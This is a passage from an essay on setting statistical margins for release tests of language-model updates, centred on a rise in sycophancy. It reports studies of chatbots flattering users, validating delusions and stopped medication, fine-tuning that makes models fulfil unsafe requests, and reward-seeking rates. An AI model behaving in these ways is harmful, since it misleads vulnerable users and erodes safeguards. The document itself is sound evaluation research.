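Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks trying to improve the training data for models that reason in Greek before they checked the effect of the seed. They trained one configuration three times, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They estimated that the variation from training was roughly twice the error from the choice of questions. To confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, they calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per configuration, and about 40 to confirm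 an effect of 3.2 points, both of which were more runs than they could do.

Those scores measure accuracy, but Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured a behavior rate, the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. They fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, the rate was 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. Part of that gap may come from random sampling of the responses, because repeated evaluations of a single trained model also gave different rates.

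Other training methods vary less from run to run. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.3 point over three training runs and 0.2 to 1.2 points over repeated evaluations of a fixed model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one setting five times with resampled training documents and concluded that a single run gave a reasonable estimate of the behavior rate in that kind of setting.

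Because these results differ so much, a developer can't use another team's figure and has to repeat its own training to get one. None of these studies repeated the whole training of a large commercial model, which would cost far more.

### A margin from disagreement among people

He and colleagues measured agreement among annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They calculated it for two separate groups of people who had labeled the same items and set

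margin = (alpha of group A − alpha of group B) × fraction

where the fraction, for example 0.5 or 0.8, controls how strict the test is. They then replaced the people in one group, one at a time, with the language model GPT-4o mini and tested whether the group's alpha stayed within the margin on average.

On movie ratings, with 19 people in each group, the margin was 0.025. Alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed. On the truthfulness of political statements, with 43 people in each group, the margin was 0.034. Alpha was 0.098 for the humans and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed because the estimates varied too much. The margin was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten repetitions.

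He and colleagues also replaced people's labels with random ones. On the political statements, this lowered alpha by only 0.008, less than a quarter of the margin. The random labels failed the test too, but with a p-value of 0.092 they came closer to passing than the language model did at 0.155. The margin is too loose here because it comes from comparing two entirely different groups, while the test replaces only one person in 43. The researchers' derivation shows that the effect of replacing one annotator shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. Repeats used to set a margin have to vary the same thing as the comparison the margin is for.

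### Reliable change from one version to the next

Clinical psychologists use a reliable-change index to decide whether a patient's score has moved by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire could explain. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied it to individual test questions. He had two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, all small open models, answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. For each question, the index is

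(new accuracy − old accuracy) / √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

where SEM is the standard error of measurement, which Cacioli estimated from how well random halves of the ten answers agreed. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the Llama pair the two errors were 0.058 and 0.062, which combine to 0.085, so the smallest change that counts is 0.167. Since accuracy over ten answers moves in steps of 0.1, this means two answers in ten.

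Llama's overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0 percent of the questions reliably improving and 10.3 percent reliably deteriorating. Qwen's rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3 percent improving and 12.7 percent deteriorating. But when Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels, he found that chance alone could produce as many deteriorations as Qwen had shown.

The index uses the same error for every question, so it counts too much noise as reliable change where answers are least predictable. Suppose both versions have an even chance of answering a question correctly. Two sets of ten answers would differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and the index would count each of those differences as reliable. Cacioli reports that using separate errors by difficulty produced an even larger number of reliable changes, but he suggests that a model designed for this kind of data would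 handle the problem better.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested each item separately and with more repeats. They studied what happens when software that calls OpenAI's models through an API has to move to a newer version. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 900 items 50 times. An item counted as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, these criteria produced almost no false changes.

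With the real labels, 12 to 24 percent of the items changed, depending on the benchmark and the pair of versions. Every comparison contained both improvements and regressions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for instance, the score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points while 8.3 percent of the items regressed. A single response per item doesn't reliably show which items regressed. Xu and Wu drew one response per item from each model and found 175 changes from correct to incorrect across all comparisons, but only 87 were reliable regressions. Some of the 80 new failures in the invented update might likewise disappear on a second attempt.

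Xu and Wu chose the 20-point threshold separately from their analysis of noise. Noise determined the smallest change they could detect, but not how large a change had to be to matter. In their results, lowering the threshold from 15 points to 10 made no difference in eight of the nine comparisons, presumably because 50 trials can rarely establish a change that small. Raising it from 20 to 25 points cut the share of changed mathematics items between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from 23 to 18 percent.

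### A tolerance for behavioral shift

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with an adjustable tolerance. The test compares the whole distribution of behavior scores from two models, such as the toxicity of their responses, and raises an alarm when the distance between the distributions exceeds the tolerance. Richter and colleagues say the right tolerance depends on the use, and they tried several ways to choose one.

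For a strict audit of toxicity, the tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3's results under two different sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of the model that had received further training on unrelated tasks. The test was also run with tolerances up to 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less, and it raised few alarms near the top of that range. For translation, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between the same model's results with and without worked examples in the prompt.

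The largest of these tolerances is 20 times the smallest, so the tolerance depends heavily on which difference the auditor treats as harmless. Adding worked examples doesn't quite repeat the same process, because it slightly improved the translations.

Like the no-detected-harm rule, the test puts the burden of proof on the person who suspects a change. The distance ignores direction, so the test can also flag an improvement, as it did when Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a better translation model. A release test for sycophancy would need to consider only increases and require evidence that any increase is small.

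### Drug limits that widen with variability

Drug regulators already let variability widen the margin when they assess some generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a generic has to show that it reaches the blood in about the same amount as the original. Normally, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts must lie between 80 and 125 percent. But with some drugs, the same person absorbs very different amounts from one dose to the next, so a company might need a very large trial to meet those limits even if the two products were identical on average.

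The European Medicines Agency therefore allows wider limits for the peak concentration in the blood when the original's variability within a person exceeds 30 percent. Regulators call this approach reference-scaled bioequivalence. The European limits are

exp(±0.760 × s)

where s is the standard deviation, within a person, of the logarithm of the peak concentration of the original drug. At 40 percent variability the limits are 74.62 and 134.02 percent. They stop widening at 50 percent variability, where they reach 69.84 and 143.19.

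Besides showing high variability, a company that wants these limits must give a sound clinical justification that a wider difference in peak concentration is irrelevant, and request the wider limits in the trial protocol. Volunteers must take the original drug more than once so that the trial measures its variability directly, and the company must show that outliers didn't inflate the variability estimate. The limits for total exposure stay at 80 to 125 percent regardless.

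The average ratio must also stay between 80 and 125 percent. *On the leveling-off properties of the new bioequivalence limits* (2011) says this condition protects against accepting two products that differ significantly. According to the consultancy BEBAC, every regulator's version of the method includes it.

For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in dose can make treatment fail or cause harm, the European agency tightens the limits to 90.00 and 111.11 percent. It classifies drugs as narrow-index case by case, on clinical grounds. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), final guidance published in May, covers scaled limits for both highly variable and narrow-index drugs. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reported that an earlier draft required narrow-index drugs to pass both the scaled test and the ordinary 80 to 125 percent test.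 An international rule is in preparation, and the FDA expects a text for consultation in June 2027.

This precedent only partly supports the argument from tolerated variation. A patient who stays on the original drug already experiences its variation from dose to dose. Users of the current model don't experience the variation between training runs, because they all use a model from one run. They do experience the random sampling of responses, but that averages out over millions of conversations, and a rise from 4.0 to 4.6 percent still means 15 percent more sycophantic answers.

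### The margin for the invented update

Suppose the developer retrains the current model several times and finds that the sycophancy rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 point between retrainings. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 point. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of about 1.2 points. Retraining with no changes would raise the true rate by more than this only about 5 percent of the time. The candidate's upper bound of 0.98 point is below the margin, so the developer would release it.

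That result depends on how precisely the developer has estimated the standard deviation of 0.5 point. If the estimate comes from ten retrainings, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.91 point, so the margin could be from 0.8 to 2.1 points. With three retrainings, the margin could be from 0.6 to 7.3 points. A developer that used the lower, more conservative end of the interval from ten retrainings, as the FDA does for M1, would set a margin of 0.80 point and hold the candidate.

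Another difficulty is that poor measurement widens the margin. The measured spread between retrainings includes evaluation noise, so a developer that tests each model on fewer prompts will see more spread. The table is for a bad candidate with a true rise of 1.5 points. The standard error is assumed to be 0.228 point at 5,000 prompts, as in the invented update, and to grow as the number of prompts falls.

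| Prompts | Margin from the measured spread (points) | Chance of release under that margin | Chance of release under a fixed 1.16-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.22 | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 4 percent | 1 percent |
| 500 | 1.66 | 8 percent | 2 percent |

The non-inferiority rule limits this effect, because using fewer prompts also raises the upper bound that has to fit within the margin. Even so, at 500 prompts the bad candidate is about four times as likely to be released as it would be under the fixed margin. The developer can largely avoid this by estimating the evaluation noise separately and subtracting its variance from the measured variance, leaving only the variation between trained models.

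### A floor under the margin

Even a perfectly measured spread can't establish whether users should have to put up with a rise of that size. Zhang and Yang keep these two questions separate in their own statistics. Where they found no effect, they calculated from the data how large an effect they could rule out, and they call the results "exclusion bounds" because nobody had decided beforehand what size of effect would matter.

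The claim that developers already tolerate the variation is also doubtful, since many have never measured it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't know that changing the seed could lower the score by 7.7 points until they tried it. A developer who had their three models and knew the scores would hardly accept the one that scored 68.7 in place of the one that scored 76.4.

A more modest defense is that run-to-run variation limits how small a margin a developer can enforce. If the developer of the invented update chose a margin of 0.5 point, retrained the current model with nothing changed, and tested the result on 5,000 prompts, it would have to hold back the new model about 43 percent of the time. With the 1.16-point margin, it would still have to do so about 14 percent of the time. A developer that ignores this variation will spend a lot of time investigating updates that have no faults.

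This is a good reason to measure run-to-run variation before choosing a margin, but it doesn't rule out a margin smaller than that variation. More than half of the models held under the 0.5-point margin would be at least 0.5 point more sycophantic than the current one, and this would affect users even if the only cause was the new seed. Most of the other rejections come from measurement error, and using 50,000 prompts would lower the share held from 43 to about 30 percent. A developer with a good reason to insist on 0.5 point could train several candidates and release one that passes, correcting for the number tested. The obstacle would be the cost of the extra training runs.

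## Taking the margin from harm to users

When the margin is based on harm to users, it is the largest rise whose consequences are acceptable. A developer that insists on a small margin should be able to say how a larger one would harm its users. If a half-point rise in sycophancy would lead more people to stop taking medicine they need than the developer is prepared to accept, the margin has to be below half a point, whatever the model's history or run-to-run variation.

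Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, apply the same principle to tests of whether a language model can simulate people in experiments. They write that the margin comes from the intended use. But when they reanalyzed 70 survey experiments, they took their margin from a statistical convention about what counts as a small effect. The principle is hard to apply because someone has to work out what a given rise in a behavior's rate would do to users.

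### From a limit on harms to a margin

The calculation multiplies three quantities:

extra harms per day = responses per day × rise in the rate × chance that one such response causes harm

The developer decides how many extra harms it would accept and solves for the rise:

margin = acceptable extra harms per day / (responses per day × chance of harm per response)

Suppose the developer of the invented update serves 100 million responses a day to prompts like those in its test. It guesses that one sycophantic response in 100,000 leads to a serious harm, and it will accept at most one extra serious harm a day. The margin is then 1 / (100,000,000 × 0.00001) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The candidate's observed rise of 0.6 points would mean six extra serious harms a day, and the upper bound of 0.98 points would mean nearly ten. Even the lower bound of 0.23 points is above the margin, so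 the developer would hold the candidate under any of the three rules in the first section.

If the guess about the chance of harm is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the margin.

| Chance of serious harm per sycophantic response | Margin (points) | Extra serious harms a day from a 0.6-point rise | Verdict under the non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 60 | hold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 6 | hold |
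| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | release |

To reach a verdict on this candidate, the developer only needs to know whether the chance of harm is below about 1 in 975,000, because the upper bound fits within the margin only if it is. That threshold would be different for another candidate, however, and testing a margin of 0.1 point would take far more than 5,000 prompts.

### Severity classes

A sycophancy rate counts each sycophantic response once, whether it is trivial or dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In one, ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea, and in another it endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

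Researchers who study harm usually rate its severity. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate medical errors using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated conversations with the chatbot Claude on a scale from none to severe. On their scale for distorted beliefs, letting a mistaken statistic pass is mild and confirming a delusion is severe.

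A developer can set a separate limit for each class of harm, so the formula gives different margins to different behaviors. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row assumes 100 million responses a day.

| Behavior | Class of harm | Acceptable extra harms a day | Chance of harm per response | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpraising a user's writing | mild | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
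| Inventing a source | moderate | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Agreeing with a delusion | severe | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |

If one behavior can cause harms of several classes, the developer calculates a margin for each class and uses the smallest.

Without such classes, a candidate could become more dangerous while its overall rate stayed the same. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers inserted harmful suggestions into a clinician's reasoning and counted how often 21 models repeated them. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 59.3 percent of the mildly harmful suggestions and 25.9 percent of the potentially fatal ones. If an update made the model repeat fewer mildly harmful suggestions but more potentially fatal ones, the total could stay the same.

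Severity is hard to grade consistently, though. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which language model judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of their automated ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" passes even when a person would call the conversation severe.

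### Experiments on what sycophantic answers do

The chance that a response causes harm is the hardest quantity to estimate. Randomized experiments have measured the first step toward harm, a change in what the user thinks or intends.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. The effects were roughly twice as large, so experiments with imagined conflicts may overstate the effects in real ones. All three experiments measured what people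 said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they actually did.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for cumulative effects in a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either talked to an assigned chatbot about personal matters every other day or used none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The sycophantic chatbot's users were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The study found no significant effect on intellectual humility or time spent with other people.

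These effects come from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic throughout, but the invented candidate flatters users in only 0.6 percent more of its responses than the current model. If the effect shrank in proportion, the average user's satisfaction would fall by about a thousandth of a point, which no trial could detect and which would hardly matter to one person. Any argument for a strict margin must therefore be based on rare, serious harms, which experiments of this size and kind can't measure.

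Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic model can still help its users. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as allocating a portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer by 0.12. With the more sycophantic version, the gap in arguments grew to 59 points and people's choices were no closer together than without AI.

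The comparison between the two chatbots matters more for a release decision than the comparison with no chatbot, because users will have one model or the other. The more sycophantic chatbot's advice was less useful as a corrective, which supports having a margin. But users still benefited from that advice, though less, so a developer that counted every sycophantic response as a harm would misdescribe the loss.

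Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82.3 percent expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings, the opposite of what happened. A developer that asks a panel of experts for its missing probability could get a similarly wrong answer.

### Users at risk and signs of harm in real conversations

Developers have published some figures on how many users might be vulnerable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

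| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the share in the first row meant about 560,000 people a week, by Platformer's calculation. OpenAI cautions that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot. The figures also don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been ill or suicidal without it.

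Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring consequences. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 percent, the chatbot's answers had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most often because it validated what the user already thought. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. They also looked for signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048 percent of all conversations. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, puts moderate potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 conversation in 245. By these figures, roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential showed signs of an actual effect.

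That is probably the best available estimate of any part of the chance of harm, but it isn't the full figure the formula requires. It applies to whole conversations that are worse than ordinary flattery, and a false belief is not in itself a serious harm. Some of the users lost money or damaged relationships, but the researchers give no rate for such outcomes. They also regard their figures as a lower bound, since people may act on bad advice and never return to mention it.

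Case reports describe serious harms without giving a rate, and nobody knows how many cases went unreported. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports, of which 102 involved delusions. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59 cases and challenged them in 3. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases in which long conversations made users very confident in outlandish beliefs.

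A developer that treated reported cases as a complete count of harm would set a very lax margin. At a 4 percent rate, the invented service produces 4 million sycophantic responses a day, or 1.46 billion a year. If the service had caused all 300 of those cases in one year, the chance of harm per sycophantic response would be about 1 in 5 million, and the margin would be almost 5 percentage points. Complaints won't correct the error, because users often don't recognize the problem. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially harmful conversations more approval than average.

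### Wrong answers in medicine and invented cases in law

In medicine, researchers have measured how often answers are dangerous, but not how often they injure anyone. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5 to 13 percent of chatbot responses to real patient questions unsafe. Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on cases that physicians had referred to specialists. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, so a hallucination rate, which counts invented facts, would not include most of them.

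A physician may catch a bad recommendation or ignore a good one. When Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 101 physicians to work through cases with and without AI, the physicians made better plans with AI, even though they often left out its useful suggestions. The chance of harm depends on who reads the answer, because a patient who asks a chatbot when no doctor is available has nobody to catch a bad recommendation.

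The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in which a party relied on content that an AI had invented, usually a nonexistent case. It contained 2,184 decisions on October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers in the United States, 158 listed an amount that someone had to pay. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still won their cases because they were right on the merits (Citizen Digital, *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*).

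These figures give a fair idea of how severe the harm is once a court notices an invented case, but not of how likely a court is to notice, because nobody knows how many filings contained invented cases that went undetected. The count also cannot show whether models are improving. It was 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and has since tripled, but lawyers may be using AI more, or judges may be checking more carefully.

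A developer filling in the formula today would be relying on evidence of very uneven quality:

| Quantity | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per day | The developer's own logs | measured |
| Rise in the rate on test prompts | Paired evaluation of both models | measured, with a known error |
| Rise in the rate in real use | Classifiers run on real conversations | partly measured, mostly after release |
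| Effect on users' judgment | Randomized experiments | measured for stated attitudes and some decisions |
| Chance of serious harm per response | Case reports without a denominator | guessed |
| Acceptable number of harms | None | chosen |

### Test prompts and real traffic

The formula multiplies a rise measured on test prompts by the number of real responses, but the rise in real use may be different. OpenAI chooses difficult conversations for its mental health tests and warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use. Its October 2025 report on an update to GPT-5 allows a comparison between the tests and ordinary use. The first column is calculated from the share of test responses that OpenAI's graders accepted before and after the update.

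| Area | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89 percent | 65 percent |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61 percent | 65 percent |
| Emotional reliance | 94 percent | about 80 percent |

The test showed the right direction each time but overstated the improvement in two of the three areas. A developer with several such comparisons could estimate how changes on the test convert to changes in real traffic. If a 1-point rise on the test usually meant a half-point rise in real traffic, the margin on the test could be twice as wide as the margin for real traffic.

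The average rate of a behavior also depends on the mix of topics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the conversations, so an update that raised sycophancy by 5 points on relationships and changed nothing else would raise the average by 0.6 point, the same as in the invented update. The developer should therefore weight its test prompts by how often each topic occurs, and also report the rate for each topic.

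### Harm that is not proportional to the rate

The formula counts each additional sycophantic response as equally dangerous. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* gives a reason to doubt this. It models a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot, and shows how each agreement can strengthen the user's belief, which then attracts more agreement.

Suppose a user comes to serious harm only after five sycophantic responses in a row, and that responses are independent. The chance of such a run is the rate raised to the fifth power, so an increase from 4.0 to 4.6 percent doubles it. The formula implies that the current model causes 40 serious harms a day (4 million sycophantic responses at 1 in 100,000). If those 40 all came from runs of five, the candidate would add about 40 more, rather than the six that the formula gives.

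The developer can keep the formula if it uses the chance of harm from an *additional* response, because almost any curve is close to a straight line over a small enough change. In this example, an additional response is five times as dangerous as the average one, so the margin falls from 0.1 to 0.02 point. But case reports and surveys can at best estimate the average chance. Testing whole conversations would help, because a developer could count how often flattery continues over many turns.

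Harm may also level off or decline. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults one of five versions of a chatbot for four weeks, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Users became most attached to a moderately warm version, and the warmest put some of them off. The study varied the intensity of the behavior, whereas a behavior rate measures only how often it occurs, so a candidate with an unchanged rate could still do more harm by flattering people more persuasively.

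### Vulnerable users inside an average

Averages can hide a large change for a small group. In OpenAI's data, about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 10,000 of the invented service's 100 million messages a day. If a candidate began to agree with all of those users but did not otherwise change, the overall sycophancy rate would rise by at most 0.01 point. That is a tenth of the strict 0.1-point margin, so the candidate would pass a large enough evaluation.

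The remedy is to give this group its own test prompts and its own margin. The table of severity classes set a margin of 0.001 point for agreeing with delusions, or 1,000 additional responses a day. No realistic evaluation could detect such a small change in ordinary traffic. But if all 1,000 occur among the 10,000 daily messages from users with signs of psychosis or mania, the same limit is a 10-point margin on prompts of that kind, which is easy to test. A 10-point margin also sounds alarmingly wide, and a developer might well reconsider the guess that only one such response in 1,000 does severe harm. If one in 100 did, the margin would be 1 point.

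A separate margin for vulnerable users should supplement the general margin, because users who show no signs of crisis may also be harmed. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs and actions were more common among more vulnerable users, but Cheng and colleagues found that the effects they measured persisted after they controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI.

### Large user numbers and the benefits of an update

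With a fixed limit on total harms, the margin shrinks as a service grows. If the invented developer's service grew to a billion relevant responses a day, its margin would be 0.01 point. A small competitor with a million a day would get a margin of 10 points, and its users could face 100 times as much additional risk per response as users of the invented service at its current size.

A developer could instead limit the risk per response. If the developer accepts one extra serious harm per 100 million responses, the margin is 0.1 point for a service of any size. The developer of the largest service would then accept ten extra serious harms a day. A regulator concerned with public health might object to that total, while an individual user has more reason to care about the risk per response. A developer could calculate both margins and use the smaller, although for a very large service that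 margin would again approach zero.

Benefits grow with the number of users too, and a formula that counts only harms ignores them. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Holding it back over a slight increase in flattery elsewhere would have left people in crisis with a worse model. The developer can include such gains by limiting the net number of harms:

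net extra harms per day = extra harms from the regression − harms that the update prevents

At its upper bound, the invented candidate causes 9.75 extra serious harms a day. If it also gave better medical answers that prevented nine a day, the net increase would be 0.75, which is within the limit of one, and the developer could release it. If those answers prevented only five, the net increase would be 4.75, and the developer would have to hold it back.

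The developer would need evidence for the nine as strong as its evidence for the harms, using a lower confidence bound rather than a hopeful estimate. Weighing benefits separately, as the European Medicines Agency prefers, would make it harder to justify a wide margin with gains that never appear. If the developer could remove the extra sycophancy in three weeks and then release the update, holding it would delay the better medical answers by three weeks, whereas the harm from releasing it now would continue for as long as the flaw remained. The better answers and the sycophancy also mostly affect different people, so even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm, some users are left worse off for the sake of others.

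## Taking the margin from the judgment of those affected

A developer that knew exactly how many people a rise in sycophancy would harm would still have to decide how many is too many. The people who would bear the harm arguably have the best claim to make that decision, either directly or through experts who answer publicly for it. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, make this argument about medical trials in which the outcome is death. They would rename non-inferiority trials "acceptable-inferiority trials." Since "acceptable" is a value judgment, it matters who makes it, and they say the loss has to be acceptable to the patient. They think it may be patronizing to assume, without asking, that nobody would accept a slightly higher risk of death in exchange for fewer side effects.

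Researchers seldom ask the people affected what margin they would accept. For *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, Attard, Totton and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had worked on 41 non-inferiority trials. Researchers had sought opinions on the margin in 24 of the trials, typically from about 14 people, but had consulted patients in only four of those 24. Of all respondents, 22 percent were "completely unconfident" that their margin reflected patients' views.

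### Delphi panels and surveys

In a Delphi panel, an organizer asks every member the same question, such as how large a rise in sycophancy they would accept. Members answer separately and anonymously, usually with reasons. The organizer circulates a summary, and members may revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers meet a rule for consensus or stop changing. According to *An overview of using qualitative techniques*, anonymity makes it harder for one person to sway the rest, but organizers define consensus in different ways and many members may drop out between rounds.

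The consensus rule matters because it can hide disagreement within a panel. *Disease burden and unmet medical need in severe hemophilia in Greece* used separate panels of six clinicians and 15 patients, who responded by email so that they would not anchor on one another's answers. The study fixed its consensus rule beforehand. A statement passed if at least 70 percent of the members agreed with it, or if the median rating was at least "agree." Under the second condition, a statement could pass with eight of the 15 patients in favor and seven opposed. Those panels rated statements about living with hemophilia, but the same could happen on a panel about tolerance margins.

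In an acceptable-loss survey, each respondent gives a number only once. Lin and Saver (2020), in *The Minimal Clinically Important Difference for Achievement of Substantial Reperfusion*, emailed 200 stroke experts, of whom 58 replied. The respondents imagined two devices for removing a clot from the brain and said how many more patients per 1,000 the better one would have to help for its advantage to be worth having. The median answer was 31 to 50, or 3.1 to 5 percentage points. If a smaller advantage isn't worth having, a smaller loss should be tolerable, so the same number can serve as a margin.

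### How a choice experiment yields a margin

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several ways. The researcher works out from their choices how much of one thing they would give up for another, so nobody has to name a number.

In *A discrete choice experiment to explore patients’ willingness to risk disease relapse* (2016), Rothery, Bojke and colleagues wanted a margin for a possible trial in which people with psoriatic arthritis would stop their medication. Stopping could spare them nausea but might bring the disease back. Patients made 12 choices between imaginary treatments that differed in relapse risk (10, 30 or 50 percent), nausea and general health. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate a weight for each feature. Raising the relapse risk from 30 to 50 percent lowered a treatment's score by 0.4906, or 0.0245 per percentage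 point. Going from some nausea to none raised the score by 0.7997. The average patient would therefore accept a rise in relapse risk of up to 32.6 percentage points (0.7997 divided by 0.0245) to be rid of the nausea.

There are reasons to doubt that figure. Three extra questions each included a treatment that was worse in every respect, and 45 percent of the respondents chose such a treatment at least once. Rothery and colleagues excluded these respondents, which left 136 patients. In earlier focus groups with 18 patients, most feared a relapse and so had not wanted to stop their medication, which is hard to reconcile with accepting 32.6 points. The experiment also implied that patients would accept 76.1 points to go from severe nausea to some nausea, although the risks they were shown differed by at most 40 points.

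The developer of the invented update could run a similar experiment. Suppose it shows users pairs of imaginary assistants that differ in how often they flatter and how many coding tasks they solve. From the choices, it estimates that each additional point of sycophancy lowers an assistant's score by 0.30 and each additional point of coding success raises it by 0.12. In the usual model,

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

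If two assistants code equally well and one is a point less sycophantic, 57 percent of users would choose the less sycophantic one. Now suppose the candidate solves 2 points more of the coding tasks than the current model. That gain is worth 0.24, so

margin = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 point

The candidate's upper bound is 0.98 points, so the developer would hold it back. If the candidate solved 3 points more of the tasks, the margin would be 1.2 points and the developer would release it.

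A margin calculated this way is a break-even point. Users would, on average, be indifferent between the current model and a candidate that used up the whole margin. The calculation also assumes that the coding gain is real. If the true gain were 1 point, the margin would be only 0.4. Willems and colleagues were surprised to find that trial protocols usually didn't include plans for full statistical proof of the advantages meant to justify a possible loss.

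A developer without time for an experiment could have a committee supply the weights. Totton (2024), in *Exploring the use of benefit-risk methods to adjust the non-inferiority margin*, ranked 45 methods of weighing benefits against risks and applied the top four to real trials. Only multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each outcome and adds up the weighted scores, produced a number for the margin. The trial teams found this useful because picking a value had felt arbitrary, but Totton warns that a single number can obscure the information behind it.

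### Margins chosen by clinicians and patients

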